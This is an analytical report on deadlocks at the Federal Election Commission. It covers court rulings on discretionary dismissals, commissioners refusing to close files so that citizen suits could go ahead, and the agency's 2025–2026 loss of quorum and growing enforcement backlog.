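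Millett's argument about New Models is still the more persuasive one. A judge can ask whether the commissioners would clearly have dismissed the case for practical reasons alone, so her argument does not depend on a word count. The statement gives little sign that they would have. If commissioners had to rely openly on discretion, they would also need to show that their practical reasons were real, and the public could judge whether a case about $3.1 million was worth pursuing.

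Rao and Millett also disagreed about the practical effect. Rao wrote in 2021 that the FEC had continued to dismiss some cases on legal grounds alone, which courts could still review, and cited one about a company called Crowdpac. In 2022 Millett looked at the cases since *Commission on Hope* in which controlling commissioners had rejected a recommendation to find reason to believe, and found that they had mentioned discretion in about two-thirds of them. Some of those references were probably sincere, and there is no matching figure for the years before 2018. Even so, a complainant whose case was dismissed despite the General Counsel's support had perhaps one chance in three that a court would agree to review the dismissal.

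### Rick Scott and New Republican

The full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear *New Models* in December 2022. Rao and Millett restated their positions in *Citizens for Responsibility v. FEC*. Three judges joined Rao, and Pillard joined Millett. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, noted that two other judges did not reveal their votes and two more did not participate. Rao wrote that Congress had deliberately made the FEC pass through "bipartisan vetogates" before it could enforce the law. In a reply excerpted on Election Law Blog, Millett accused the court of letting a minority of commissioners make law while a "sleight of word" kept judges from examining it.

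The next case concerned Rick Scott, then the Republican governor of Florida. Scott became chairman of a super PAC called New Republican in May 2017, stepped down that December, and announced a run for the Senate in April 2018. Campaign Legal Center's *Opposing Special Interest Loopholes in Campaign Finance Law Enforcement* gives the complainant's side, since the center's affiliate brought the suit. In that account, the super PAC was nearly dormant before Scott arrived. It raised more than $2 million by the end of March 2018, launched a new website the day he announced his run, and spent over $29 million on the race, almost all of it to help him or attack the Democratic incumbent, Bill Nelson.

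End Citizens United, a political action committee that supports stricter campaign finance rules, filed two complaints. The first claimed that Scott had been a candidate since 2017 and had failed to register and file reports. It also claimed that New Republican had illegally handled "soft money" (money raised outside FECA's limits) while a candidate controlled the group. The second claimed that Scott and the super PAC had coordinated its advertisements. Scott and New Republican denied all the allegations.

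The General Counsel recommended finding reason to believe some of the allegations in the first complaint and waiting to act on the second. In 2021 the commissioners split 3–3 and then voted 5–1 to close the file. The controlling commissioners, Allen Dickerson, Sean Cooksey and Trey Trainor, questioned the legal case against Scott. They also cited prosecutorial discretion, saying that an investigation would be expensive and that the FEC had a "substantial backlog of cases".

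The backlog was a plausible reason, because the commission had spent much of the previous two years without a quorum. But the commissioners had also split 3–3 on a motion to dismiss the registration and reporting charges as a matter of discretion, so the FEC had considered using its discretion and had not agreed to do so.

End Citizens United sued. The FEC did not defend the dismissals in the district court, so New Republican stepped in to defend them. In January 2024, Rao wrote for a divided panel that the court could not review the first dismissal because the controlling commissioners had referred to discretion. They had given only legal and evidentiary reasons for the second, so the panel reviewed it and unanimously upheld it. The complainant had relied mainly on the timing of the advertisements, while Blaise Hazelwood, who ran the super PAC after Scott left, had sworn that she placed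 them without consulting the campaign.

Pillard dissented on the first complaint. She argued that an agency exercises discretion only when a majority of its members votes to do so, and here a majority had agreed only to close the file. Courts had asked for statements of reasons to make review possible, so she called it "perverse" to let a minority use one to prevent review.

Rao replied that no provision of FECA requires four votes to dismiss a complaint. Since Ginsburg's opinion in *DCCC*, courts had treated a deadlock as a dismissal and looked to the controlling commissioners for the reasons behind it. Rao saw nothing in those cases requiring judges to ignore one kind of reason.

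The point about consistency is fair, and it shows the weakness of treating three commissioners as the agency. But FECA also requires a majority of the members for decisions that do not need four votes, and three of six is not a majority. The failed motion makes it especially hard to say that the commission chose to use its discretion.

Pillard also objected, more narrowly, that the controlling commissioners had invoked discretion only for the registration and reporting charges, and had dismissed the soft-money charges for legal reasons or lack of evidence. Rao answered that the charges were connected, since there could be no soft-money violation unless Scott was already a candidate, and that the commissioners had invoked discretion over "this Matter" as a whole. If Rao's reading is right, a discretionary reason for dropping one charge can also protect the dismissal of related charges.

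### The full court's rehearing

On October 15, 2024, the full court threw out the panel's judgment and agreed to rehear the case. In the same order, *End Citizens United PAC v. Federal Election Commission* (2024), the D.C. Circuit told the parties to address whether *Orloski* was correct to let courts set aside dismissals that are arbitrary as well as those based on legal error. Rao had questioned that part of *Orloski* in a footnote to the panel opinion. A separate D.C. Circuit order (2024) requires a related suit by the Campaign Legal Center to wait for the outcome.

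The judges heard nearly three hours of argument on February 25, 2025. Sullivan (2025) reported in *En Banc DC Circ. Wrestles With FEC Enforcement Discretion* that several were skeptical of the existing rule. Judge Michelle Childs worried that commissioners could "always inject prosecutorial discretion" into their decisions. Erin Murphy, a lawyer for New Republican, denied that her position came down to magic words. Judge Robert Wilkins replied that they were at least "the right words".

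Judge Gregory Katsas, who had joined Rao's opinions in both *New Models* and the Scott case, asked about statements that jumble legal and discretionary reasons. He asked why the court should assume that the discretionary reasons would have been enough when it could review the legal ones and send the case back. His question was close to Millett's argument. Murphy answered that if the statement was ambiguous, the court could not conclude that the FEC had acted contrary to law.

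Rao and Judge Justin Walker focused on whether End Citizens United had standing, which requires a concrete injury that a court can remedy. The group says it lacks accurate information about Scott's finances that it needs to inform the public. Walker asked how the old records would help it in Scott's next election, in 2030. Kevin Hancock, the group's lawyer, replied that the voters in *Akins* had been allowed to seek information from the previous decade. Rao noted that End Citizens United does not claim to represent voters.

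The court could resolve the case in several ways, and some of them could be combined.

| Possible ruling | Effect on deadlocked cases |
|---|---|
| A minority of commissioners cannot invoke the FEC's discretion | Courts could review deadlocks whatever reasons the controlling commissioners gave |
| Courts may review the legal reasons in a mixed statement | Purely discretionary dismissals would stay immune, but cases like *New Models* would not |
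| *Orloski* was wrong about arbitrary dismissals | Courts could correct misreadings of FECA but might have to accept unreasonable judgments about the evidence |
| End Citizens United lacks standing | The case would end and the current rule would survive |

The vote to rehear the case suggests that a majority had doubts about the panel's decision, but judges' questions at a hearing don't reliably predict their votes. Reason's *What Happened to End Citizens United PAC v. FEC?* remarked on the delay more than sixteen months after the argument. On August 10, 2026, the FEC's case page still listed no opinion from the full court. Until one appears, *Commission on Hope* and *New Models* still bind district judges, even though the panel's 2024 judgment has no effect.

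### What the end of *Chevron* changes

The Supreme Court has made it easier for complainants to win the cases that courts do review. Under *Chevron* (1984), judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. In FEC cases, this could favor the controlling commissioners. If three commissioners read FECA narrowly and three read it broadly, a court might defer to the narrow reading because its supporters had blocked the case. Weintraub called this "deadlock deference".

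In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Courts should therefore no longer uphold a dismissal that rests on a reasonable but mistaken reading of FECA. A court's answer would also bind both blocs of commissioners and could settle questions that a deadlock leaves open. The answer will not always favor enforcement, since a judge may conclude that the narrow reading is better.

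The parties to a pending suit over money in Georgia's Senate elections still dispute how far a court must defer to the FEC's interpretation of the law. David Lewicki and Vladimir Shklovsky say that someone passed $5 million through intermediaries to hide its source. The FEC declined to investigate, against the General Counsel's advice, and closed the case in July 2024. In *Plaintiffs' Combined Reply in Support of Their Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), they argue that the FEC is still asking the court to uphold any "sufficiently reasonable" interpretation. That standard comes from a 1981 Supreme Court decision on which *Chevron* later relied, and they say it ceased to apply when *Chevron* was overruled.

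They are probably right about interpretations of the statute. They acknowledge that the effect on the FEC's readings of its own regulations is less certain, and cite a 2025 district court decision that preserves deference to those readings. Judges also still defer to the FEC's view of the evidence, so *Loper Bright* would not have helped End Citizens United with its claim about coordinated advertisements.

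Lewicki and Shklovsky also challenge the timing of statements of reasons. All six commissioners voted to close their case, but three of them explained the dismissal only afterwards. The plaintiffs say that an agency must give its reasons when it acts, not afterwards. Late statements are common. The one in the Scott case came about five weeks after the vote to close the file, and those in Sekhon's case took more than seven months. If the court agrees with the plaintiffs, commissioners who block a case will have to give their reasons before they close it.

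The end of *Chevron* does not help a complainant whose case the commissioners dismissed partly on discretion, because under *New Models* the judge never decides what FECA means. The end of *Chevron* may even make such dismissals more common, because controlling commissioners who can no longer count on deference to their legal views have more reason to cite discretionary grounds, such as the cost of an investigation.

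## What happens when the commissioners cannot agree to close a case?

If the commissioners deadlock on a complaint and then cannot agree to close the file, the case stays open and secret, and the complainant may eventually win the right to sue the accused directly. By 2020, Democratic commissioners who lost votes to investigate were refusing to close the file, then refusing to let the FEC defend itself when the complainant sued over the delay. The D.C. Circuit largely blocked this tactic in October 2024 by ruling that even a failed vote can count as acting on a complaint. One suit from an unclosed case, against affiliates of the National Rifle Association (NRA), has survived so far. In September 2026 the court dismissed the NRA's challenge without deciding whether it had merit.

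### From an open file to a citizen suit

For decades the commissioners closed deadlocked cases almost automatically. They voted 6–0 to close the cases behind *DCCC* and *Common Cause*, and 5–1 to close the one behind *Commission on Hope*, though that last vote came a year after the deadlock (McPhail, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington*, 2026).

Closing the file ends the FEC's work on a complaint, leads to publication of the votes, and gives the complainant 60 days to challenge the dismissal. Until the file is closed, the votes stay confidential unless the accused consents in writing to their release. Commissioners who favored enforcement often voted to close because they hoped a court would then overrule their colleagues. After the D.C. Circuit's 2018 ruling on prosecutorial discretion, they had much less reason to hope for that.

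While a case remains open, the complainant can also sue over the delay once the FEC has gone 120 days without acting. Missing that deadline does not by itself break the law, so a judge must decide whether the delay was reasonable. But if three commissioners refuse to authorize a defense, nobody appears for the agency, and the judge may enter a default judgment based only on the complainant's account.

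If the FEC then misses the court's 30-day deadline to act, the complainant may bring a citizen suit. Congress created this remedy in 1976, but complainants apparently did not use it until 2018, according to the Justice Department's filing in the NRA case, *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (Shumate and Roberts, 2026).

### Heritage Action's seven secret votes

The Campaign Legal Center complained that Heritage Action for America, a conservative advocacy group, had not named the donors who funded its independent election spending. Most of the dates below come from Judge Carl Nichols's 2023 opinion in *Heritage Action for America v. Federal Election Commission*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

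| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 16, 2018 | The Campaign Legal Center files its complaint with the FEC |
| February 2021 | The center brings a delay suit, and the FEC never appears in court |
| April 6, 2021 | Commissioners split 3–3 on reason to believe and 3–3 on closing the file |
| January 2022 | They split 3–3 again on closing the file |
| March 25, 2022 | Judge Timothy Kelly rules that the FEC has unlawfully failed to act and gives it 30 days |
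| April 7, 2022 | Two motions to find reason to believe fail, 3–2 and 3–1, and two motions to close fail 3–3 |
| May 3, 2022 | Kelly finds that the FEC has not complied and permits a citizen suit |
| May 5, 2022 | The center sues Heritage Action |
| June 7, 2022 | Commissioners vote unanimously to close the file |
| July 13, 2022 | The file becomes public |
| July 17, 2023 | Nichols dismisses the citizen suit |

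In the first vote, two Democrats and an independent wanted to proceed and three Republicans did not. By the time Kelly allowed the citizen suit, the commissioners had voted on the case at least seven times without his knowledge.

Heritage Action sued the FEC for concealing them, and Nichols ruled in its favor. He reasoned that a 3–3 vote on reason to believe is itself a dismissal, which the FEC must promptly disclose. Without four votes the FEC cannot investigate, so any later vote would rest on the same evidence as the first. He also held that the April 7 votes had satisfied Kelly's order, so the Campaign Legal Center had no right to bring its citizen suit.

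Nichols was right about the evidence, but commissioners can change their minds without any evidence. McPhail cites a case about the American Conservative Union in which the commissioners deadlocked in December 2016 and approved a settlement in October 2017. This is only one case, but it shows a deadlock need not be final.

Another judge on the same court disagreed with Nichols two months later. In CREW's dispute over the American Action Network, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2023) held that the FEC did not dismiss the complaint until it closed the file, years after the deadlock. The date mattered because CREW had 60 days from the dismissal to sue.

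### Does a failed vote count as acting?

The D.C. Circuit took up these questions in a case about 45Committee, a group that had spent money on the 2016 presidential election. The Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint in August 2018 saying the group should have registered as a political committee. In March 2020, it sued the FEC for failing to act on the complaint. That June, the commissioners split 2–2 on whether there was reason to believe the group had broken the law, and 2–2 on whether to defend the suit. Several motions to dismiss the complaint also failed on party lines.

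In November 2021, a judge who did not know about the June 2020 votes entered a default judgment and gave the FEC 30 days to act. On December 7, within the deadline, a motion to find reason to believe failed with three commissioners in favor, two against and one abstaining, but nobody told the court. 45Committee had obtained a heavily redacted record of the June 2020 votes and asked the judge to infer that the FEC had acted, but the judge declined to speculate and allowed a citizen suit. The December vote became known only after the commissioners closed the file in August 2022. A second judge then dismissed the citizen suit.

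The D.C. Circuit upheld that dismissal on October 8, 2024, in *Campaign Legal Center v. 45Committee, Inc*. Chief Judge Srinivasan (2024) rejected the Campaign Legal Center's argument that the FEC acts only when it decides to investigate or dismiss. He wrote that when the FEC has done nothing about a complaint, the complainant can demand that it take some step in the enforcement process, and that a reason-to-believe vote is such a step. A vote that fails 3–3, or even 0–6, satisfies the court's order just as a successful vote does.

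Srinivasan argued mainly from the structure of the statute, which lets a complainant challenge either a failure to act or a dismissal. If "failure to act" meant failing to find reason to believe, both kinds of suit would raise the same grievance. The appeals court applied this ruling to Heritage Action in January 2025 and upheld the end of that citizen suit too, though not for Nichols's reasons.

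Srinivasan rejected the idea that a deadlock automatically dismisses a case. If the commissioners do not vote to dismiss it, the case remains open and they may vote on it again. He left undecided whether the FEC may keep such votes secret.

This reading of "act" is reasonable, but if a vote fails and the case stays open, the complainant can't say that the FEC has done nothing and has no dismissal to challenge. Srinivasan expected a dismissal and then a new lawsuit, but no rule he cited requires the commissioners to dismiss the case. Refusing to close a file once helped complainants, but it may now hurt them. Commissioners who oppose enforcement can also prevent a citizen suit by getting the motion to a vote within the 30 days, even if it fails.

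### How many votes close a file?

FECA requires a majority of the sitting commissioners to dismiss a complaint. That means four votes when six commissioners are in office, and three when there are four or five. Srinivasan confirmed that three votes can be enough.

The FEC's 2007 enforcement policy required at least four votes to dismiss a case, and McPhail reads Directive 10, an internal FEC rule, as requiring four too. Directive 10 also defeats any motion whose supporters all belong to one party. The 2024 policy that replaced the 2007 one specifies no number of votes but does not repeal Directive 10. The best reading is that FECA requires only a majority and the FEC's own rules raise the minimum to four. A dismissal by three votes would break those rules but might still be valid under the statute.

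The difference would not have changed the result in the Heritage Action, 45Committee or NRA disputes, because the motions to close all failed to win a majority. The vote was 3–3 in Heritage Action's case and 2–3 in the NRA's.

### Giffords and the NRA

In 2018 the Campaign Legal Center and the gun-safety group Giffords filed four complaints about the NRA's political arms. According to the FEC's case page, the groups alleged that the NRA had used shell corporations and shared vendors to coordinate spending with at least seven federal candidates. Such coordination would have made the spending illegal contributions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) identifies the alleged recipients as Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and several Senate campaigns.

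Giffords sued the FEC for delay in April 2019, and this time the FEC defended itself. The commission lacked a quorum for 16 months of 2019 and 2020. On February 23, 2021, with one commissioner recused, a motion to find reason to believe failed 3–2 and a motion to close the file failed 2–3. The FEC reported both votes to Judge Emmet Sullivan.

Sullivan accepted the delay up to that point but ruled on September 30 that the FEC could not let the case languish for months after an inconclusive vote. He gave it 30 days to decide whether there was reason to believe the law had been violated. On October 26 the commissioners again discussed the complaints and failed to close them. Sullivan found on November 1 that the FEC had not complied, and Giffords sued the NRA entities the next day. The commissioners did not close the file until August 2022, as Giffords' *Response re 90 Motion for Relief from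 Judgment and Orders* (2025) records.

In January 2024 the NRA asked Sullivan to throw out his ruling against the FEC. After the *45Committee* decision, the NRA's *Reply to opposition to motion re 90 Motion for Relief from Judgment* (2025) argued that the February 2021 vote was an "act" and so left Sullivan nothing to decide. McPhail answered that *45Committee* concerned an agency that appeared to have done nothing. Sullivan knew about the failed vote and objected to the lack of progress after it, so another failed vote could not fix the problem.

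McPhail's distinction fits Srinivasan's opinion, which says that what counts as compliance depends on what the complainant was entitled to demand. It would also help fill the gap that opinion left. A judge could order the commissioners to finish a stalled case by either investigating or dismissing it, and a dismissal would at least give the complainant a decision to challenge. But Srinivasan also wrote that FECA does not entitle a complainant to any particular outcome. Three commissioners who refuse to close a file could cause the delay that allows a citizen suit.

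On September 4, 2026, the D.C. Circuit dismissed the NRA's appeal without considering whether Sullivan had been right. Judge Wilkins (2026) wrote in *Giffords v. Federal Election Commission* that the NRA could not appeal because it had never become a party to Giffords's suit against the FEC. It had joined in November 2021 only to get access to sealed records, then waited more than two years to challenge the judgment. Campaign Legal Center's *Giffords v. Federal Election Commission Opinion* (2026) incorrectly describes the dismissal as affirming the lower court.

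Giffords can therefore continue its citizen suit, and the NRA may still argue in that suit that the FEC had acted. In *45Committee*, the second judge could reconsider that issue because the accused had not been a party to the first suit, the FEC had defaulted, and new facts had emerged. Only the first reason clearly applies to the NRA, so it may have a harder time reopening Sullivan's ruling.

### Was the strategy "weaponization"?

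In May 2022, three Republican commissioners, Dickerson, Cooksey and Trainor, publicly objected that their colleagues had refused to close the file in eight cases after a final vote on the merits. They said the Democrats were "weaponizing a nominal housekeeping act" to suggest that the commission had not begun work it had already finished.

The Justice Department made a broader accusation in January 2026. Shumate and Roberts wrote that a "partisan bloc" had used an unlawful "concealment scheme" in more than a dozen FEC cases to help advocacy groups sue their political opponents. Both lawyers had represented 45Committee in its appeal, but much of their evidence comes from Ellen Weintraub, the Democratic commissioner they call the scheme's architect. Weintraub said that she had "quite consciously and intentionally" cast the votes that determined how these cases proceeded, and that this departed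 from past practice.

Weintraub saw the strategy as a proper response to the D.C. Circuit's rulings on dismissals. If she voted to close a case, judges would defer to the commissioners who had blocked enforcement, or decline to review the dismissal. She told The New York Times that she was using "the small amount of leverage" she had. She did not assume that courts would agree with her about the law, but thought a citizen suit had "a better shot".

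McPhail adds that Weintraub's Republican opponents had not yet given their reasons when they asked her to close these files. They published them 13 months after the first deadlock on Heritage Action and 26 months after the one on 45Committee. A vote to close would have let those unwritten reasons become the agency's official explanation. That is a fair objection, but seeing the reasons earlier might not have changed Weintraub's vote, since she mainly objected to how much weight courts gave them.

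McPhail is less convincing about secrecy. He blames the accused groups for it, because FECA lets them waive confidentiality and they waited to do so until a court had ruled against the FEC. But 45Committee consented on November 19, 2021, and five months later the judge still did not know how the commissioners had voted. Heritage Action consented on March 31, 2022, and Kelly still had not been informed on May 3. Consent allowed the FEC to disclose the votes but did not require it to. At the time, the agency needed four commissioners to authorize a defense before it could give a judge even a sealed summary, and the bloc that wanted enforcement was withholding its votes.

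Judges of various views criticized the FEC's conduct. One called it "unseemly", another called it "disturbing", and four members of the D.C. Circuit expressed concern. Refusing to close a file was probably lawful, since a deadlock does not end a case. In April 2021 Dickerson and others unsuccessfully proposed a rule making dismissal automatic after a deadlock, which suggests that no such rule existed. The commissioners also had the power to refuse to defend the agency. The fault was in combining the two refusals so that judges authorized lawsuits in the mistaken belief that the FEC had done nothing. Sullivan's ruling for Giffords did not rest on that mistaken belief.

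The Justice Department also objects that three commissioners set in motion lawsuits that Congress meant to require four votes. But Congress wrote the citizen-suit provision into the same law, and a complainant who uses it must still prove the violation in court. The process still burdens the accused. By early 2026, the NRA had faced more than seven years of proceedings, and no court had decided whether it broke the law.

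Heritage Action and the NRA are both prominent conservative groups, but Shumate and Roberts do not compare the two groups' treatment with that of similar groups on the left. The cases could therefore reflect either political targeting or the Democrats' general preference for more enforcement.

### Has the FEC changed its practice?

The commissioners closed all three files between June and August 2022. Shumate and Roberts attribute the closures to pressure from the courts and the Senate. At a Senate confirmation hearing that year, the newest commissioner, presumably Dara Lindenbaum, promised to push for disclosure of votes.

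The FEC then made it much harder to keep failed votes from judges. Stevenson, Contino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Brief for Appellee the Federal Election Commission* that since 2023 the General Counsel's office has had to file a record of the commissioners' votes under seal when a complainant sues. McPhail dates the change to August of that year and indicates that the filing no longer depends on four commissioners authorizing a defense. A judge in a case like Heritage Action's should now learn about a failed vote before ruling.

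The FEC also delayed the effect of a successful vote to close. Since April 2024, a case has closed 30 days after the vote, when the agency notifies both sides and publishes the file, according to an FEC press release (2024). Previously, the complainant's 60 days could start running before the file was public. The new schedule also gives commissioners 30 days to write their reasons. Trainor and colleagues defended this in 2025, arguing that commissioners cannot explain a decision until they have debated it. Commissioners asked to close a case must still vote before they see the reasons, so this part of Weintraub's dilemma remains.

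If a court sends a case back, the FEC now promises to notify the accused within 48 hours and tell them about any deadline. They can then submit more information before the commissioners act again. The policy took effect on February 18, 2025, according to PRIA's *Statement of Policy Regarding the Notification of Respondents in Matters Under Review* (2025).

None of these changes forces the commissioners to close a deadlocked case. On a full commission, three commissioners can still keep a case open indefinitely. Since April 30, 2025, the FEC has had too few members to close a case even if they all agree.

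## How does a deadlock differ from a missing quorum?

Commissioners deadlock when they disagree. When the FEC has fewer than four commissioners, it lacks a quorum and cannot do its main work even if they all agree. The FEC usually loses its quorum because presidents and senators leave seats empty after commissioners depart. It lost its quorum in 2008, twice in 2019–2020, and again after April 30, 2025. The latest lapse had lasted more than 19 months by December 7, 2026, when the Senate was due to vote on two nominees whose confirmation would end it.

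### Why each vacancy makes action harder

The quorum follows from the four-vote rule, since three commissioners cannot cast four votes. The threshold stays at four when seats are empty, so each departure raises the share of the remaining members who must agree.

The last column of this table assumes, for illustration, that each commissioner has an 80 percent chance of supporting a motion and decides independently of the others.

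| Commissioners in office | Votes needed | Fewest who can block | Chance that the motion passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 3 | 90% |
| 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 | 74% |
| 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 41% |
| 3 or fewer | Impossible | Nobody can act | 0% |

Real commissioners often vote in blocs, so the percentages are not forecasts. But they show that a commission can deadlock more often after a resignation even if nobody's views have changed.

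This probably happened before the 2019 lapse. From February 2018 to August 2019 the FEC had only four commissioners, so a single dissent could stop a case and count as a split vote in the figures that FEC staff compiled for Congress. That may account for part of the 2019 peak, but it cannot explain the jump after the summer of 2008, when all six seats were full.

Under the rule, one party cannot act alone no matter how many seats are empty, which protects against partisan enforcement. But vacancies also make the commission less able to do anything else, including work that both parties support.

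### The lapses of 2008 and 2019–2020

The first lapse lasted about six months. President George W. Bush had appointed three commissioners temporarily while the Senate was in recess, and their appointments expired at the end of 2007, leaving two commissioners in office. Democrats opposed giving one of the three, Hans von Spakovsky, a full term because of his record on voting rights at the Justice Department, and Republicans would not confirm the others without him. Von Spakovsky withdrew in May 2008, and the Senate filled the vacancies in June.

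The second lapse took longer to develop. Ann Ravel resigned in February 2017 and Lee Goodman in February 2018, and nobody replaced either of them until December 2020. When Matthew Petersen resigned on August 31, 2019, three commissioners remained. Two months later, the Center for Public Integrity blamed President Trump and the Senate for failing to agree on how to fill any of the three seats.

According to the 2023 edition of Garrett's briefing for Congress, Trump first nominated Trey Trainor for Petersen's seat in September 2017 and resubmitted the name three times before the Senate held a hearing in March 2020. Trainor took office on June 5, 2020, and restored the quorum, but the FEC lost it again when Caroline Hunter resigned on July 3. The Senate confirmed three commissioners on December 9, giving the agency six members for the first time since 2017.

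Those December votes show that senators can act quickly when they want to. The Senate received two of the nominations, including Shana Broussard's, on October 30 and confirmed both people within six weeks. Broussard, a Democrat, was confirmed 92–4. The two Republicans, Allen Dickerson and Sean Cooksey, were confirmed 49–47 and 50–46.

### How the FEC lost its quorum in 2025

The commission began 2025 with six members. Cooksey resigned on January 20 to work for Vice President Vance. Trump then removed Ellen Weintraub, the Democratic chair, in a letter dated January 31. Weintraub and several Democratic senators called the removal illegal. The commission canceled three open meetings in February and March, according to Garrett, and resumed with its four remaining members. Dickerson resigned on April 30, when his term ended, and the commission lost its quorum the next day.

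Trainor left on October 3 to run for Congress in Texas. Only two commissioners remained, Democrats Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum. Raw Story's *'We are hobbled'* (2026), which summarizes a CBS News investigation, notes that the commission had no member from one of the major parties for the first time in its history.

When the commission went from three members to two, it also lost the ability to schedule or cancel public meetings, NOTUS reported. The commissioners had foreseen this and canceled the rest of the year's meetings before Trainor left, while they still had enough members to do so, according to NOTUS's *‘Hobbled’ Campaign Finance Regulator Cancels Public Meetings Until 2026* (2025).

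Trump nominated two Republican lawyers, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on February 11, 2026, more than nine months after the quorum lapsed. The Republican Senate took another nine months to give them a hearing. A person familiar with the committee's work blamed unfinished paperwork, according to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026). The committee approved both nominees on December 1. Greenwood (2026) reported in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that the full Senate expected to vote on the evening of December 7 on a list of more than 100 Trump nominees, and that confirmation was likely.

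According to *Federal Election Commission Poised to Regain Quorum* (Gordon and Svoboda, 2026), Stow would take Trainor's seat until April 2029 and Woodson would take Dickerson's until April 2031. The seats that Cooksey and Weintraub held would remain empty.

### What continues without a quorum

The FEC stays open when it loses its quorum. Campaigns must still file their financial reports, and the staff still publish them, flag excessive contributions and missing data, run training sessions and answer questions about filing. *Statement of Chair Shana M. Broussard on the One-Year Anniversary* (Broussard, 2026) explained that the General Counsel's office also accepts new complaints and writes recommendations on them. Nobody can act on those recommendations. Weintraub described the same situation in 2019 testimony quoted in Government Executive's *Federal Election Commission Faces Growing Backlog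 in Enforcement Docket* (2019): "Work on the enforcement docket can proceed, but nothing can get resolved."

A deadlock mostly stops contested work, while a missing quorum also stops uncontested work. Even fines for late reports, which the commissioners rarely dispute, have to wait. NOTUS found that as of late April, the FEC had imposed no fines in fiscal year 2026. The commission also cannot answer an advisory opinion request, even when the answer is obvious, or approve a settlement that the respondent wants to sign.

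Agreement between the parties in Congress does not help either. In July 2026, Representatives Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, asked the FEC for help with a problem involving artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026). The agency could not write a rule or issue formal guidance on any subject.

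A deadlock usually ends in a dismissal that the complainant can challenge in court. Without a quorum there is no dismissal to challenge, so the complainant can sue only over the delay.

Tom Moore, a former FEC staff member, told NOTUS that Congress let complainants sue violators directly "precisely for moments like this one". A missing quorum removes one obstacle to such a suit. The *45Committee* ruling allows commissioners to satisfy a court's order with a failed vote, but without a quorum they cannot vote at all. The harder step is persuading a judge that the delay was unreasonable when the agency had no legal power to act. Judge Sullivan ruled against the FEC in the NRA case in September 2021, but the commission had regained its quorum more than nine months earlier. The FEC cannot authorize a defense in these suits, as the Federal Election Commission (2026) told a court in April when Senate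 Majority PAC, a Democratic super PAC, sued over a stalled complaint.

### The backlog and the five-year limit

In the 12 months before the quorum lapsed, the FEC closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in civil penalties, according to CBS News figures cited by Raw Story. From May 2025 to October 2026, it resolved none. Pending cases rose from 154 to 307 in a year.

| Date | Pending enforcement cases |
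|---|---|
| 2021, after the previous lapses | 452 |
| April 2025 | 161 |
| About October 2025 | 154 |
| December 2025 | 190 |
| March 2026 | 195 |
| October 2026 | 307 |

The figures for 2021 and April 2025 come from Campaigns & Elections' *New Chair Takes Over a Paralyzed Federal Election Commission*, and those for December and March come from NOTUS's *The FEC’s Investigation Backlog is Growing* (2026). The total fell slightly in 2025 while the commissioners could not vote to close any cases, so the counts may not all cover the same kinds of cases. The steep rise after March 2026 coincides with the midterm campaign, when rivals file more complaints.

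In 2021, the backlog was almost 50 percent larger than the 307 that Public Citizen's *FEC Shutdown Nears One-Year Mark With No Quorum, No Consequences* (2026) calls an all-time record. The commission reduced the 2021 backlog fairly quickly, by 60 percent in a calendar year, according to Broussard's official biography, the Federal Election Commission's *Shana M. Broussard*.

Many of those cases were contentious. Most of the cases in the staff's count for 2021 had at least one split vote, but the commissioners seldom split on every vote in a case. That was a better outcome than forecast in December 2020, when the quorum returned and Connecticut Public (2020) quoted a prediction that all but the most trivial cases would end in partisan deadlock.

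The present backlog may be harder to clear because the FEC has fewer people to work on it. The agency had 250 employees in January 2026, the fewest since 1990, according to NOTUS. Campaigns and committees reported 503 million transactions in fiscal year 2024, up from 45 million in 2012.

Time is the more serious problem. Greenwood reported that about 100 of the 300-odd cases are approaching the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. These may include cases with up to 18 months left, since the FEC's quarterly enforcement report, *Status of Enforcement 3rd Qtr 2026* (2026), lists cases within 18 months of the limit. Some of those could still produce a penalty if the commissioners moved quickly, but an investigation followed by settlement talks can easily take longer than 18 months. The New York Times expects dozens of dismissals, in a passage reproduced in Political Wire's *Federal Campaign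 Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026).

Restoring a quorum cannot undo all the effects of a lapse. The law stays in force while the commission lacks a quorum, but a later commission can enforce it only against violations still within the statute of limitations.

### Is a missing quorum worse than a deadlock?

Public Citizen, which has criticized the FEC's deadlocks for years, says that having no enforcer is "far worse than a politically divided agency", because even the divided commission dealt with the most flagrant violations. Adav Noti of the Campaign Legal Center told CBS News that there was now "blanket impunity for lawbreaking". His statement is compatible with his 2025 argument for leaving the commission without a quorum, but anyone who prefers having no quorum has to accept that impunity.

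Bradley Smith, a former Republican chairman of the FEC, doubts that the impunity is real. He told NOTUS that "no decent attorney" would advise a client to break the law because the FEC lacked a quorum. He has a point about cautious clients, because lawyers may treat a tied vote as permission but can't predict how a future commissioner will vote. Someone who breaks a clear rule in 2026 could face a full commission in 2028, well before the five-year statute of limitations expires.

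But the risk shrinks as the lapse goes on, and a campaign focused only on winning the next election may not care about a fine three years later. For clear violations, a missing quorum does more damage than a deadlock, because a divided commission could still have punished them. The difference is smaller on disputed questions of law, where a full commission might well have deadlocked anyway.

### Disabling the agency without changing its law

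To abolish the FEC or strip it of its enforcement powers, both chambers of Congress would have to pass a bill and the President would have to sign it, unless Congress overrode a veto. Vacancies can stop enforcement with much less effort. It is enough for the President to nominate no one or for a Senate majority to decline to vote, and FECA sets no deadline for either. Nobody has to defend the result as a policy, and each side can blame the other or paperwork delays.

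The three-seat limit gives no protection against this. It restricts who may fill a seat but does not require anyone to fill it.

The main safeguard against losing a quorum is the rule that lets commissioners stay after their terms expire. By May 2023 only two of the six commissioners, Dickerson and Lindenbaum, were serving unexpired terms, so without the rule the FEC would have lost its quorum two years earlier than it did. But the rule doesn't stop commissioners from leaving for other jobs, and it did not keep Weintraub in office when Trump ordered her out.

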